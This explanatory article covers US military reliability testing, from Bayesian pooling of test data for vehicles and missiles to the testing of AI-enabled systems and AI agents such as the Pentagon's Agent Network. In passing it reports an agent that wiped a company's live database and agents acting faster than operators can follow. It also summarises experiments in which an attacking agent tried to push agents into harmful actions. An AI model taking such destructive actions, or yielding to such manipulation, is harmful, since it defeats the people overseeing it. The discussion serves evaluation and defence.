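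Operational tests are short, so it is tempting to add their data to the much larger developmental record. Suppose the Marten's night sight must run for an average of 60 hours between failures, and the Army has these (invented) results:

| Test | Hours | Failures | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Operational | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| Both together | 1,200 | 16 | 75 |

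The combined average of 75 hours per failure passes comfortably, but soldiers, who will use the sight, averaged only 33. The combined average is higher because engineers accounted for five sixths of the hours. If they ran the sight for another 1,000 hours with another ten failures, the combined average would rise to 85 hours without any new evidence about how long the sight lasts in the field.

The difference in failure rates between the two tests is probably real. If the sight failed at the same rate in both, each of the 16 failures would have a one-in-six chance of occurring in the operational test, and the chance of at least 6 occurring there would be about 4 percent.

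The operational test can't settle the matter by itself, though. Testers often assume that failures occur at random at a constant rate. On that assumption, the limits of a confidence interval for the average time between failures are:

lower = 2T ÷ χ²(upper tail, 2r + 2)

upper = 2T ÷ χ²(lower tail, 2r)

Here T is the number of hours, r is the number of failures, and χ² is a value from the chi-squared distribution. For an 80 percent interval, testers use the values that cut off 10 percent at each end of the distribution. With 200 hours and six failures, the limits are 400 ÷ 21.06 and 400 ÷ 6.30, or about 19 and 63 hours. The required 60 hours is just inside this interval. A sight that met the requirement exactly would have six or more failures in 200 hours about one time in eight.

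The Army could run a longer operational test to get more data. But the council suggested in 1998 that troubled programmes, where the data is needed most, may have the smallest testing budgets because they spend so much on development.

### How statisticians combine the two

A better method uses the developmental data without assuming that the sight fails equally often in both settings. Write the two failure rates as λ_D and λ_O, for developmental and operational testing, and link them with a factor k:

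λ_O = k × λ_D

If k is 3, the sight fails three times as often with soldiers as in developmental testing. Analysts who pool the developmental and operational data assume that k is exactly 1, and those who discard the developmental data assume that k could be anything. Past programmes suggest an assumption between these two. Statisticians can express it as a prior, a set of probabilities for k chosen before they see the operational results, and then update it with those results using Bayes's rule.

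To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developmental average of 100 hours is exactly right and k can take only five values. The probabilities in the third column are invented, but a real analyst would take them from similar programmes.

| k | Average hours between failures in the field | Probability before the operational test | Chance of exactly six failures in 200 hours | Probability after the test |
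|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 20% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 30% | 10.4% | 31% |
| 3 | 33 | 25% | 16.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 25 | 15% | 12.2% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the third and fourth columns, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The sight meets its requirement only if k is 1 or 1.5. The test lowered the probability of that from 30 percent to about 11 percent. The best single estimate is about 41 hours, a little above the 33 that soldiers achieved and far below the combined average of 75.

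The programme manager might object to this prior and give k a 60 percent chance of being 1, with 10 percent for each of the other values. The probability that the sight meets its requirement then falls from 70 to 24 percent. The two analysts now disagree much less than before, and each can see what the other is assuming. This approach lets operational testers use developmental data without assuming that workshop results will hold in battle, though it doesn't resolve the policy dispute over integrated testing.

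A hierarchical model extends the idea to a family of related weapons. In the model, each weapon has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution that is estimated from the data. The fewer test hours a weapon has, the more its estimate moves from its own record toward the family's average.

### The Stryker vehicles

Dickinson and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle built in several versions on a shared chassis. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between "system aborts", failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service or stop it from entering service. In 2003 the vehicles had 131 aborts in 192,793 miles of developmental testing and 68 in 66,749 miles of operational testing. The average distance between aborts fell by a third, from 1,472 miles to 982.

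The operational test lasted only two weeks, so some versions had hardly any aborts. The statisticians therefore combined data from both tests and eight versions, using one factor, δ, for the change in reliability between tests. δ multiplies the distance between failures, so a value below 1 means the vehicles did worse in operational testing. They gave δ a deliberately vague prior instead of one based on past programmes.

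The estimate of δ was 0.83, which corresponds to a 17 percent fall in reliability. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.53 to 1.26, so the vehicles might have lost almost half their reliability or become somewhat more reliable. Under the model, the probability of a fall was 83 percent.

| Version | Developmental average (miles) | Operational aborts and miles | Operational data alone, with 95% interval | Combined model, with 95% interval |
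|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 1,580 | 35 in 29,982 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Commander's vehicle | 2,196 | 1 in 8,494 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Engineer vehicle | 717 | 13 in 3,771 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | No data | 0 in 1,967 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

The commander's vehicle best shows the method's value. Its operational average of 8,494 miles came from a single abort, and none of the six vehicles had driven more than about 2,000 miles. The model's estimate of 2,664 miles is much easier to believe, because the Army hadn't made any major design changes since developmental testing that could explain a fourfold improvement. The model also gives an estimate for the medical vehicle, which had no developmental data and no aborts, by relying entirely on data from the other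 vehicles.

The combined estimates have narrower intervals for the versions with few aborts. Dickinson and colleagues describe the estimates as more accurate as well as more precise, but the study couldn't show that they were more accurate because it did not compare them with the vehicles' later reliability in service.

The infantry carrier gives some reason for caution about the combined model. It had more operational data than any other version, and those data put it below the 1,000-mile requirement, but the combined model puts it above. The engineer vehicle's combined estimate is also higher than the top of the interval from its operational data alone. For the three versions with at least 12 aborts in operational testing, the average distance between aborts was 46 to 60 percent shorter than in developmental testing, which suggests that a shared fall of 17 percent was too small for them.

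Borrowing developmental data may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the combined model also lets the risk of failure change with distance driven, while the operational-only analysis assumes it stays constant. An official deciding whether to buy the infantry carrier should ask for both results and for a version of the model that lets the factor differ between vehicles.

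The method was still unusual when Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman described it for a wider audience in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. They wrote that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability used only data from the last phase of testing, typically because that phase examined the most representative version. The National Research Council had criticized a more basic problem in *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012), the lack of progress in giving developmental and operational testers access to each other's data.

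### When borrowing fails

As with the Triton drone, design changes can leave earlier results out of date. The Stryker version with a large gun was not among the eight in the model. Tananko et al. report that tests in 2003 revealed a variety of problems, especially in its ammunition-handling system, which the programme redesigned between 2003 and 2006. The 2003 failures could help engineers decide what to check in the new design, but a statistician who counted them as failures of the new design would be measuring the old one.

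Failures that never occurred in developmental testing are harder to predict. Multiplying a failure rate by three is reasonable if soldiers break the same things as engineers, only more often. But if no Javelin missile had ever stuck in its tube during developmental testing, the estimated rate for that failure would be zero, and tripling it would still give zero. A prior can include an allowance for unknown faults, but the size of that allowance would be largely guesswork.

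Combining results from different settings works better for some questions than for others. A 2004 National Academies study of the Stryker pointed out that every successful attempt to load the vehicle onto a C-130 aircraft is evidence that it fits, whether it happened in a test or a training exercise. Effectiveness and survivability usually depend on the situation, so testers can't combine those results as easily.

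The model's assumptions sometimes produce its conclusion. Fronczyk and colleagues also analysed an imaginary family of four vehicles that went through three rounds of tests and repairs. The model showed all four becoming more reliable, from about 50 miles between failures to about 60 and then about 90. A conventional analysis of the same data showed improvement in only two. They explain that they had built the improvement into the model by assuming that repairs always help. The model therefore could not have shown a repair making a vehicle worse.

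Their version of the Stryker model has a similar restriction, because it doesn't allow a vehicle to be more reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing. This assumption is usually safe, but Dickinson and colleagues' model allows reliability to be either higher or lower in operational testing.

Checking old predictions against later experience is the best protection. In 1998 the National Academies study recommended that the services archive all their approved reliability data, including contractors' data, and keep performance records for as long as a weapon is in service. These records would also give statisticians a better basis for choosing k. The study said the department should stop using reliability growth models to judge suitability if a model's predictions persistently failed to match test and field results.

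### What a perfect record proves

Sometimes there are no failures to analyse. If a missile has a reliability of p, and each launch is independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A low value of p would make a long run of successes very unlikely. The lowest value that testers can't rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5 percent of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

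| Successes without a failure | Reliability is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

To demonstrate 95 percent reliability, the Marten would therefore need 59 hits without a miss, almost three times the number of live shots in its operational test. A single miss would raise the requirement to 93 shots. After n shots without a miss, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

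The rule also works for distance. The medical Stryker drove 1,967 miles without an abort, and dividing by 3 gives about 656 miles, almost exactly the lower limit of 657 in the table of Stryker results. The vehicle was required to average 1,000 miles between aborts, but its own operational data could establish only that it averaged at least about 657.

The 95 percent confidence describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular missile is good enough, which would also depend on what the testers believed beforehand. The rule also requires independent trials of an unchanged design. If engineers repair a fault after shot 40 and then record 19 hits, they have only 19 successes for the new design, unless they can justify using the earlier results. The same conditions apply when evaluators use the rule to estimate an upper limit on how often an AI agent does something dangerous.

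The rule also applies to a weapon tested part by part. Suppose each of the Marten's ten parts succeeds in 100 separate trials. The chance of this is p₁¹⁰⁰ × p₂¹⁰⁰ × … × p₁₀¹⁰⁰, which equals R¹⁰⁰, where p₁ to p₁₀ are the parts' reliabilities and R is their product. The lower limit for R is therefore 97 percent, the same as 100 successful launches of complete missiles would give. But R is the missile's reliability only if the connections between the parts never fail and the parts work as well together as they did on the bench. Launching complete missiles tests those assumptions.

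Tests of complete missiles can also mislead if the launches are too easy, as the Predator's good-weather flights could. If engineers fired only on clear mornings and recorded 299 hits in a row, they could infer a reliability of at least 99 percent on clear mornings, but they still wouldn't know how the missile performs in smoke.

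## How does the US military test systems that contain AI?

The US military puts AI systems through developmental and operational testing, as it does other weapons, but it also has to test the data used to train them. If the Marten's motor fails, engineers can use its drawings to work out why, but an image-recognition model has no drawings because it learned to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled pictures. Whether it will recognise a tank in snow depends largely on what those pictures showed.

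The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies however the department buys the system. It concentrates on supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers, because testing methods are most mature there. It does not apply to generative AI, such as chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. The department plans to update the manual when test procedures for them mature.

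The Department of Defense's guidance for developmental testers is advisory. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates a guidebook on AI-enabled systems to 27 February 2025. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control, such as undersea drones, but not decision aids that only advise people.

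The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a testing framework and more detailed guidance in 2024. Lugo and Davis (2026) explain in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that these help programmes set standards for models whose results vary and find the range of conditions in which a model performs acceptably.

### Which rules still apply?

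So far the rules have changed less than the offices that wrote them. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026 and showed no changes to it. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page still had sections on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in April 2026. In November 2025, Lugo and Davis included the CDAO's guidance in a list of documents for programme offices. The rules could soon change, since the department plans to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026.

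In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). A later reform grouped it with the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test facilities, under the same official (Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*). That official must therefore both get AI to troops quickly and oversee developmental testing and the places where much of it happens. The test office remains outside this structure.

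### A tank-finder for the Marten

Suppose the Army adds a tank-finder to the Marten's sight. It is a model that searches the thermal picture and draws a box around anything it classifies as a tank. The soldier still decides whether to fire. (The tank-finder and its numbers are invented.)

The manual distinguishes four kinds of data:

- Developers use **training data** to teach the model.
- They use **validation data**, drawn from the same population, to check its progress and adjust its settings.
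- Developers and testers share the **test data**, which they use to assess the finished model.
- Government testers keep the **independent test data** from the developers. It has no examples in common with the other three sets and includes unfamiliar conditions.

The hidden set matters because a model can do well on familiar pictures for the wrong reasons. For example, if most of the tank pictures came from one training area, the model may have partly learned to recognise that area's trees.

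Two of the measures in the manual are recall, the share of tanks that the model finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that contain tanks. Suppose the shared test set has 1,000 pictures with a tank and 1,000 without. The tank-finder finds 950 of the tanks and draws one box in each of 50 empty pictures. Its recall is 95 percent, and so is its precision, because 950 of its 1,000 boxes contain tanks.

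But in the field, fewer than half of the views contain a tank. If one view in 100 does, then in 10,000 views the model will find 95 of the 100 tanks and draw false boxes in 495 of the other 9,900. The same model's precision is then 95 ÷ 590, or 16 percent. This is one reason the manual calls for data that represent the conditions of use.

The independent test then shows that recall falls to 70 percent in snow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), from a study for the Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. Interpolating between tested conditions is also riskier than with the Marten's motor, because a model might handle bare ground and deep snow but fail in patchy snow.

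**Integration.** Engineers now move the model from a laboratory computer to a small chip in the sight. To make it fit, they compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, and recall drops from 95 to 91 percent. Each picture takes half a second to process. In that time a tank moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels five metres, so the box on the display trails behind the tank. Tests of the original model on a fast computer would have revealed neither problem. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and to examine the model with the equipment and people around it.

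Tests with operators come next, and a more accurate model doesn't always win them. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a 95 percent reliable AI may do worse in use than a 90 percent reliable one if operators struggle to correct its errors. Suppose the model is right a fraction p of the time. Operators correct a fraction c of its errors and wrongly overrule a fraction w of its right answers. The chance that the soldier and model together get it right is:

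p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Many military systems depend on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but Helmer and colleagues say that testers don't currently check this assumption effectively. Suppose operators overrule 2 percent of a model's right answers. If the model is right 95 percent of the time but a confusing display lets operators catch only 10 percent of its errors, the model and operators together are right 93.6 percent of the time. If the model is right only 90 percent of the time but a clearer display lets operators catch 70 percent of its errors, the combined figure is 95.2 percent.

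Testing a model with people is much slower than testing it alone. A computer can run the model on 100,000 pictures overnight, whereas a test with people might have only tens of participants. If 30 soldiers each look at 100 views through a sight that uses the model, an error that occurs once in 1,000 views will come up about three times in the whole test. Testers can plant extra errors, but soldiers who see one every few minutes will probably trust the sight less than they would in war.

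The manual also calls for testers to measure operators' workload and response time, and to assess whether operators can predict what the system will do and notice unexpected behaviour soon enough to prevent harm.

In the operational test, an infantry company uses the sight in realistic missions, and a second company with the old sight provides a baseline, as the older helicopters did for the Longbow. The opposing force knows about the tank-finder, so it hides tanks under nets and puts out heated decoys. The manual requires survivability tests to include attempts to deceive the AI or to poison its data by slipping misleading examples into the material it learns from. The operational testers judge whether the company can stop tanks, so a tank-finder with excellent recall could still fail if soldiers waste their missiles on decoys.

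After a system is fielded, the programme needs a plan for monitoring it and criteria for retesting it. Testers must help detect data drift, which is a change in the pictures the model receives, for example because the army has moved from a desert to a forest. They must also support ways to warn operators of problems or return to an earlier version of the model.

For the tank-finder, the evidence and the reasons for further testing might look like this:

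| Stage | Evidence passed to the next stage | Reasons to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Precision, recall and weak conditions, with the versions of the data and model | Retraining or new data |
| Integration | Accuracy and speed on the sight's own chip | A new camera, chip or method of compression |
| Tests with operators | How often soldiers catch errors or overrule right answers | A new display or different training for soldiers |
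| Operational test | Whether the company stops more tanks, and in which conditions | A new enemy, a new mission or a substantial update |
| Monitoring | Errors from the field and new pictures for retraining | Drift, or errors that earlier tests did not reveal |

The manual leaves the exact triggers to each programme. They are hard to choose for the tank-finder, because pictures from the field don't come with the right answers. If both the model and the soldier miss a tank, there may be no record of the error. The programme can still watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden drop in boxes per hour, but a drop could also mean there are fewer tanks.

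### When the model changes every month

The Marten might get a new seeker every few years, but developers could retrain the tank-finder every month. The Army can't send a company into the field for two weeks to test every retrained version.

The National Academies committee agreed with the test office that systems with lethal effects or other critical missions need an operational test before troops receive a substantial update. It suggested that the test could be a "mini-OT", perhaps in a realistic simulation, with the amount of testing depending on how much had changed. The committee expected most later versions to need less testing than earlier ones.

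That is sensible for small changes, but retraining can also alter performance in conditions it wasn't meant to affect. Suppose developers add pictures taken in snow to the training data, and recall in snow rises from 70 to 88 percent while recall in the desert falls from 95 to 90. On a test set divided equally between the two, average recall rises from 82.5 to 89 percent, even though a unit in the desert would be worse off. Testers therefore need to repeat the old tests as well as check the repair, and to look at the results for each condition separately.

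Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, so testers can't simply add this month's successes to last month's.

Frequent updates can also make the hidden test data less useful, because developers who get a score after every version gradually learn what raises it, even if they never see the pictures. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time to cover more conditions, which should also help with this problem.

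### What has happened since the 2023 study?

In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, testing and maintaining AI. The Pentagon's test office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI. An official from that office told the committee that the department had very few, if any, operational examples to learn from and almost no earlier studies of military AI testing.

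The committee also found no clear distinction between developmental and operational testing of AI. The Air Force had traditionally finished one before starting the other. This sequence suited aircraft, but the committee thought it did not work for AI models, which must be retrained and retested as conditions change.

Some testing tools were already good. On Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, one developer had used hidden test data to cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But these tools measured the accuracy of individual models, mostly for image recognition, and did not yet show how a whole system would perform.

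The 2024 manual supplied the missing formal guidance, and the developmental guidebooks followed. The test office also sponsored university research, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). That project worked on a best-practice guide for testing AI and on methods for checking how well an optical sensor works in real-world conditions.

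Developmental and operational testing are still not clearly separated for systems that contain AI. Only the government's testers hold the independent data, which distinguishes their evidence from the developers'. But under the manual, operational testing can include tests of a model by itself, whereas for an ordinary weapon like the Marten, a laboratory test of the seeker alone would not count as operational testing. Operational testing also continues into the years after fielding.

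Lack of expertise may be the harder problem. The committee said in 2023 that the test office lacked the people and knowledge to carry out its AI plans across the department. After the staff cuts of 2025, GAO found that the remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

### The gap between policy and paperwork

A programme office has to turn this guidance into its own plans. Lugo and Davis studied how well the guidance supports that work on the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They used a hypothetical AI programme that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they used a hypothetical conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights.

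They worked through five planning tasks for both and checked whether the official documents specified what the office should write, who was responsible and when to decide. They rated the support for the AI programme as explicit, partial or absent.

| Planning task | Support | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for the origin, labelling or versions of training data |
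| Testing | Explicit | Direct support, if the office also uses the CDAO's guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Support after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles, but no required document or review to check them |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the AI programme, the study found a "policy-to-artifact gap", meaning that relevant policies existed but the required planning documents often left them out. If the tank-finder began missing tanks, for example, an office without a complete release record might not be able to tell whether the cause was bad data, a tampered model or a software fault.

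Only one author, who had experience of defence acquisition, assigned the ratings, so the study could not measure whether another expert would agree. Lugo and Davis chose the five tasks from ten candidates because they covered likely trouble spots for AI, so the four partial ratings out of five cannot be used to estimate how often the guidance falls short in general. They also examined policies rather than the plans of real programmes, which may have filled gaps in the policies.

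The study's list of documents also omits DoD Manual 5000.101, although the manual applies to the software pathway. The manual requires records of data and model versions, a monitoring plan and criteria for renewed operational testing. These requirements fill part of the gap, but they don't specify how much drift should trigger a new test. If the omission was an oversight, it supports the study's claim that the relevant rules are too scattered.

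Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the software pathway for AI, whose standard documents would include these requirements. That would help an office that doesn't know what to ask for, but filling in the documents wouldn't establish that the tank-finder works in snow.

### Claims of success in combat

Neither the manual nor the software-pathway study gives operational test results for a real AI system. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, pointed to combat instead, telling a House subcommittee that the military operation Epic Fury was "proving the power and scope" of AI-enabled warfare. He said the question was no longer whether it worked, but how to extend it to more than three million users.

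Combat can provide evidence that a test range can't, but this claim does not include a success rate or a comparison with units that lacked the AI. The Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also came into doubt once people examined how the Army had counted. To support a similar claim about the tank-finder, the Army would need to record how many boxes were wrong, how many tanks it missed and what soldiers did in response. Outsiders have been less likely to see such figures since the test office withdrew its annual reports from public view in July 2026.

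### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and commanders make every decision. The CDAO leads the programme with three regional military commands, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. The CDAO plans to build a framework for agents first and deploy the initial targeting agents within the first year.

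The department has promised that Agent Network will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement does not say who will test the agents, what they will measure, or whether the agents must pass before commanders rely on them. The CDAO both leads the programme and writes guidance on testing AI, so an outside tester would matter for the same reasons as with the Marten.

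It is also unclear which AI-specific rules apply. The agents probably use large language models, which the 2024 manual does not cover. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that don't act physically, so it probably doesn't cover Agent Network either. The general rules on operational testing could still apply, but they were not written for agents.

Keeping a commander in charge helps catch bad options that appear on the screen, but it is less effective when the agent leaves something out. If an agent overlooks a report that a building is full of civilians, the commander may see nothing unusual about the option it presents, just as an empty radar screen over Bosnia could mean that a valley was empty or that the radar's view was blocked. A test with operators would need to include missing information as well as wrong information.

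Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) quotes both sides of the argument over whether agents are ready. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so some tasks are too complex for them to do reliably. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also cites one that wiped a company's live database. Their comments don't establish how often an agent will misread an intelligence report, which testers would have to measure on realistic material.

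Monitoring agents may also be difficult. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own. The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and said governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

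## Does the precedent carry over to AI agents?

The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously, but it developed its test methods for missiles, tanks and aircraft. Much of that experience is useful for testing AI agents, particularly the lesson that a system can be bad even when its parts are good. It is less useful for proving that an agent can't do something dangerous, because weapon testers usually want to prove that a system can do what its users need.

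### Model, agent and deployed system

Testers can examine AI at three levels. The model is the trained AI itself. The agent is the model with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a memory and lets it act in a loop. The deployed system is one or more agents together with their users and the organisation around them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to examine whether current test methods are adequate for agents that assist commanders.

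| Level | What testers look at | Nearest weapon test | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to set questions and problems | A bench test of the Marten's seeker | The seeker has one job, but the model has no fixed mission |
| Agent | Whether the model and scaffold complete tasks in a laboratory | Developmental firings of a complete missile | The agent's tools and memory may change after the test |
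| Deployed system | What the agents and their users do in real work | The initial operational test | Users and tasks vary far more than infantry companies do |

The first row is the loosest match. The Marten's seeker must lock on at 2,500 metres because the missile has to hit tanks at that range, so engineers can derive the seeker's specification from the mission. A model's developer can't do this, because one customer may use the model to draft letters and another to run a computer network. If the model solves 80 percent of a set of programming problems, the developer has no mission against which to judge whether that is enough.

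A seeker does the same job in a missile as on the test bench, though perhaps less well, whereas a model may gain abilities when someone adds a search tool or a file for notes. But for a simple chatbot with no tools, testing the model comes close to testing the product, so a model evaluation isn't always a component test.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military sources, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work on operational testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation or military AI policy. For each practice, they worked out what testers have to assume about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

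| Testers assume that | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can describe the possible behaviour well enough to sample it | An agent works out its own steps towards a goal |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | An agent may gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
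| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange messages that no tester has seen before |
| A person can notice a problem and step in | An agent may act too fast, or in ways that its operator can't follow |

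Richard and colleagues write that a case for trusting a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. They think agents cause the most trouble for the connecting argument. Suppose a company says its agent will never email customer records to outsiders, and reports 200 test runs in which it never did. The claim is clear and the evidence may be accurate, but the company has only a weak argument that those 200 runs resemble what the agent will do after six months of real work, with a longer memory and a new email tool.

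They conclude that the public record can't support broad claims about how such systems will behave. Narrower claims may still be recoverable if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they specify the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle, though a battlefield is harder to describe in advance.
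- Testers can recognise a bad plan from the agent's steps, even when its final answer looks fine.
- Separate software checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out.
- The agent's results vary from run to run by no more than a declared amount.

The third claim depends less than the others on understanding the model. If the email software blocks every attachment sent outside the company, it will do so however clever the agent is. But this protection applies only to that deployment, so someone who runs the same model in a different scaffold doesn't have it.

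The review uses public material, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and written rules tend to leave out what experienced testers do informally. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, ran no experiments, and mostly inferred how well the assumptions hold for AI agents from descriptions of agents and test methods. They left the last assumption, about human supervision, for later work. The review is therefore a well-organised list of reasons for concern, but it can't show how large any of the problems are in practice.

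Some weapons broke these assumptions too. The Patriot's behaviour changed the longer it ran, and the C-17's effect on paratroopers depended on the other aircraft in the formation. Agents break more of the assumptions at once, partly because of features that customers want.

### Why good agents can make a bad team

The assumption about parts and wholes, which Richard and colleagues call composability, is closest to the experience with weapons. Testing the parts reduces the work of testing the whole system only if the parts behave together roughly as they did alone and the engineers know how the parts connect.

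In the Marten, engineers decide in advance what signal the seeker sends to the steering fins. An AI agent usually passes work to another by writing a message in ordinary language, which the second agent has to interpret. Testers have no specification to check that message against, and the second agent may misread it even if it did well on the testers' own messages. If the agents share a memory, one misleading entry can change the behaviour of all of them at once.

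The review lists four ways in which this can go wrong:

- The team does something that testers can't trace to any one agent.
- Each agent produces a sound answer, but the answers don't fit together. In one of the review's scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for the same operation. Each plan is reasonable, but they assume different troop positions and timetables.
- An error gains authority as agents pass it on. If one agent reports that a bridge is probably intact, the next may write that it is intact, and a third may send a convoy across it.
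- The result depends on how the agents are connected as well as on how good each one is.

Testing the whole team is the obvious remedy, but the number of possible teams grows quickly. If each agent can use any of four models, there are 64 combinations for three agents and 1,024 for five. Testers can cover every pair of choices with far fewer tests, but this works only if most faults come from interactions among a few choices, and nobody has established that for agents.

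The results are also noisy. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose one team of agents succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 65 percent. With 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so testers will often rank the worse team higher. They would need about 1,500 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

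The review quotes an earlier report's warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". To rebuild confidence in the whole team, the review proposes that testers measure how far the team departs from what tests of its members predicted, and that they test the messages between agents. They could garble a message on purpose and check whether the error grows or fades as it passes along the chain. They could also plant known faults and see whether the team catches them. The review also proposes reopening a team's approval whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes.

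### What experiments show about assembly

Experimental evidence indicates that the scaffold matters, though most of it concerns ordinary office work. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the framework, a ready-made software package for building agents. It tested every combination of three models and three frameworks on six kinds of task. The tools, the arrangement of the agents and the scoring stayed the same, but each framework kept its own built-in instructions and error handling.

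On average, the best and worst models were 14.2 percentage points apart within the same framework, and the best and worst frameworks were 12.4 points apart with the same model. The largest highlighted gap was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 90.4 percent on a set of travel tasks in one framework and 59.5 percent in another.

Two kinds of task measured security. An attacking agent, the same in every test, talked to the agent under test and tried to make it do something harmful. These are the shares of attacks that failed in the travel-planning tests:

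| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 60.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

Attackers succeeded against Gemini 40 percent of the time in LangGraph and about 6 percent in LlamaIndex. GPT-5-mini was the hardest model to attack in smolagents, but Haiku was the hardest in the other two frameworks. A customer who chose the safest model from tests in one framework could therefore choose the wrong model for another.

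One failure closely resembles the interface faults in weapons. The smolagents framework made the model use a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by asking the simulated user too many questions. When it reached the limit on questions, it misread the error message and retried up to 23 times. The other models didn't do this in smolagents, and GPT-5-mini didn't do it in the other frameworks.

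These results don't show that frameworks generally matter as much as models. Emde and colleagues deliberately chose three mid-priced models of similar ability, so the choice of model would probably matter more in a comparison between a weak model and a leading one. Random variation also inflates both averages, because the gap between the best and worst of three noisy scores is almost never zero. If three frameworks were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gap would still be about 8 points.

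In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) mostly kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. When a framework required models to write their plans in a strict format, accuracy fell by up to 32 points because the models got the format wrong. When many agents had to coordinate, success ranged from above 90 percent to below 30 percent depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

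Richard and colleagues cite this study alongside Emde's as evidence that frameworks matter about as much as models. The study supports the weaker claim that assembly can have a large effect. Orogat and colleagues also ran most configurations only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

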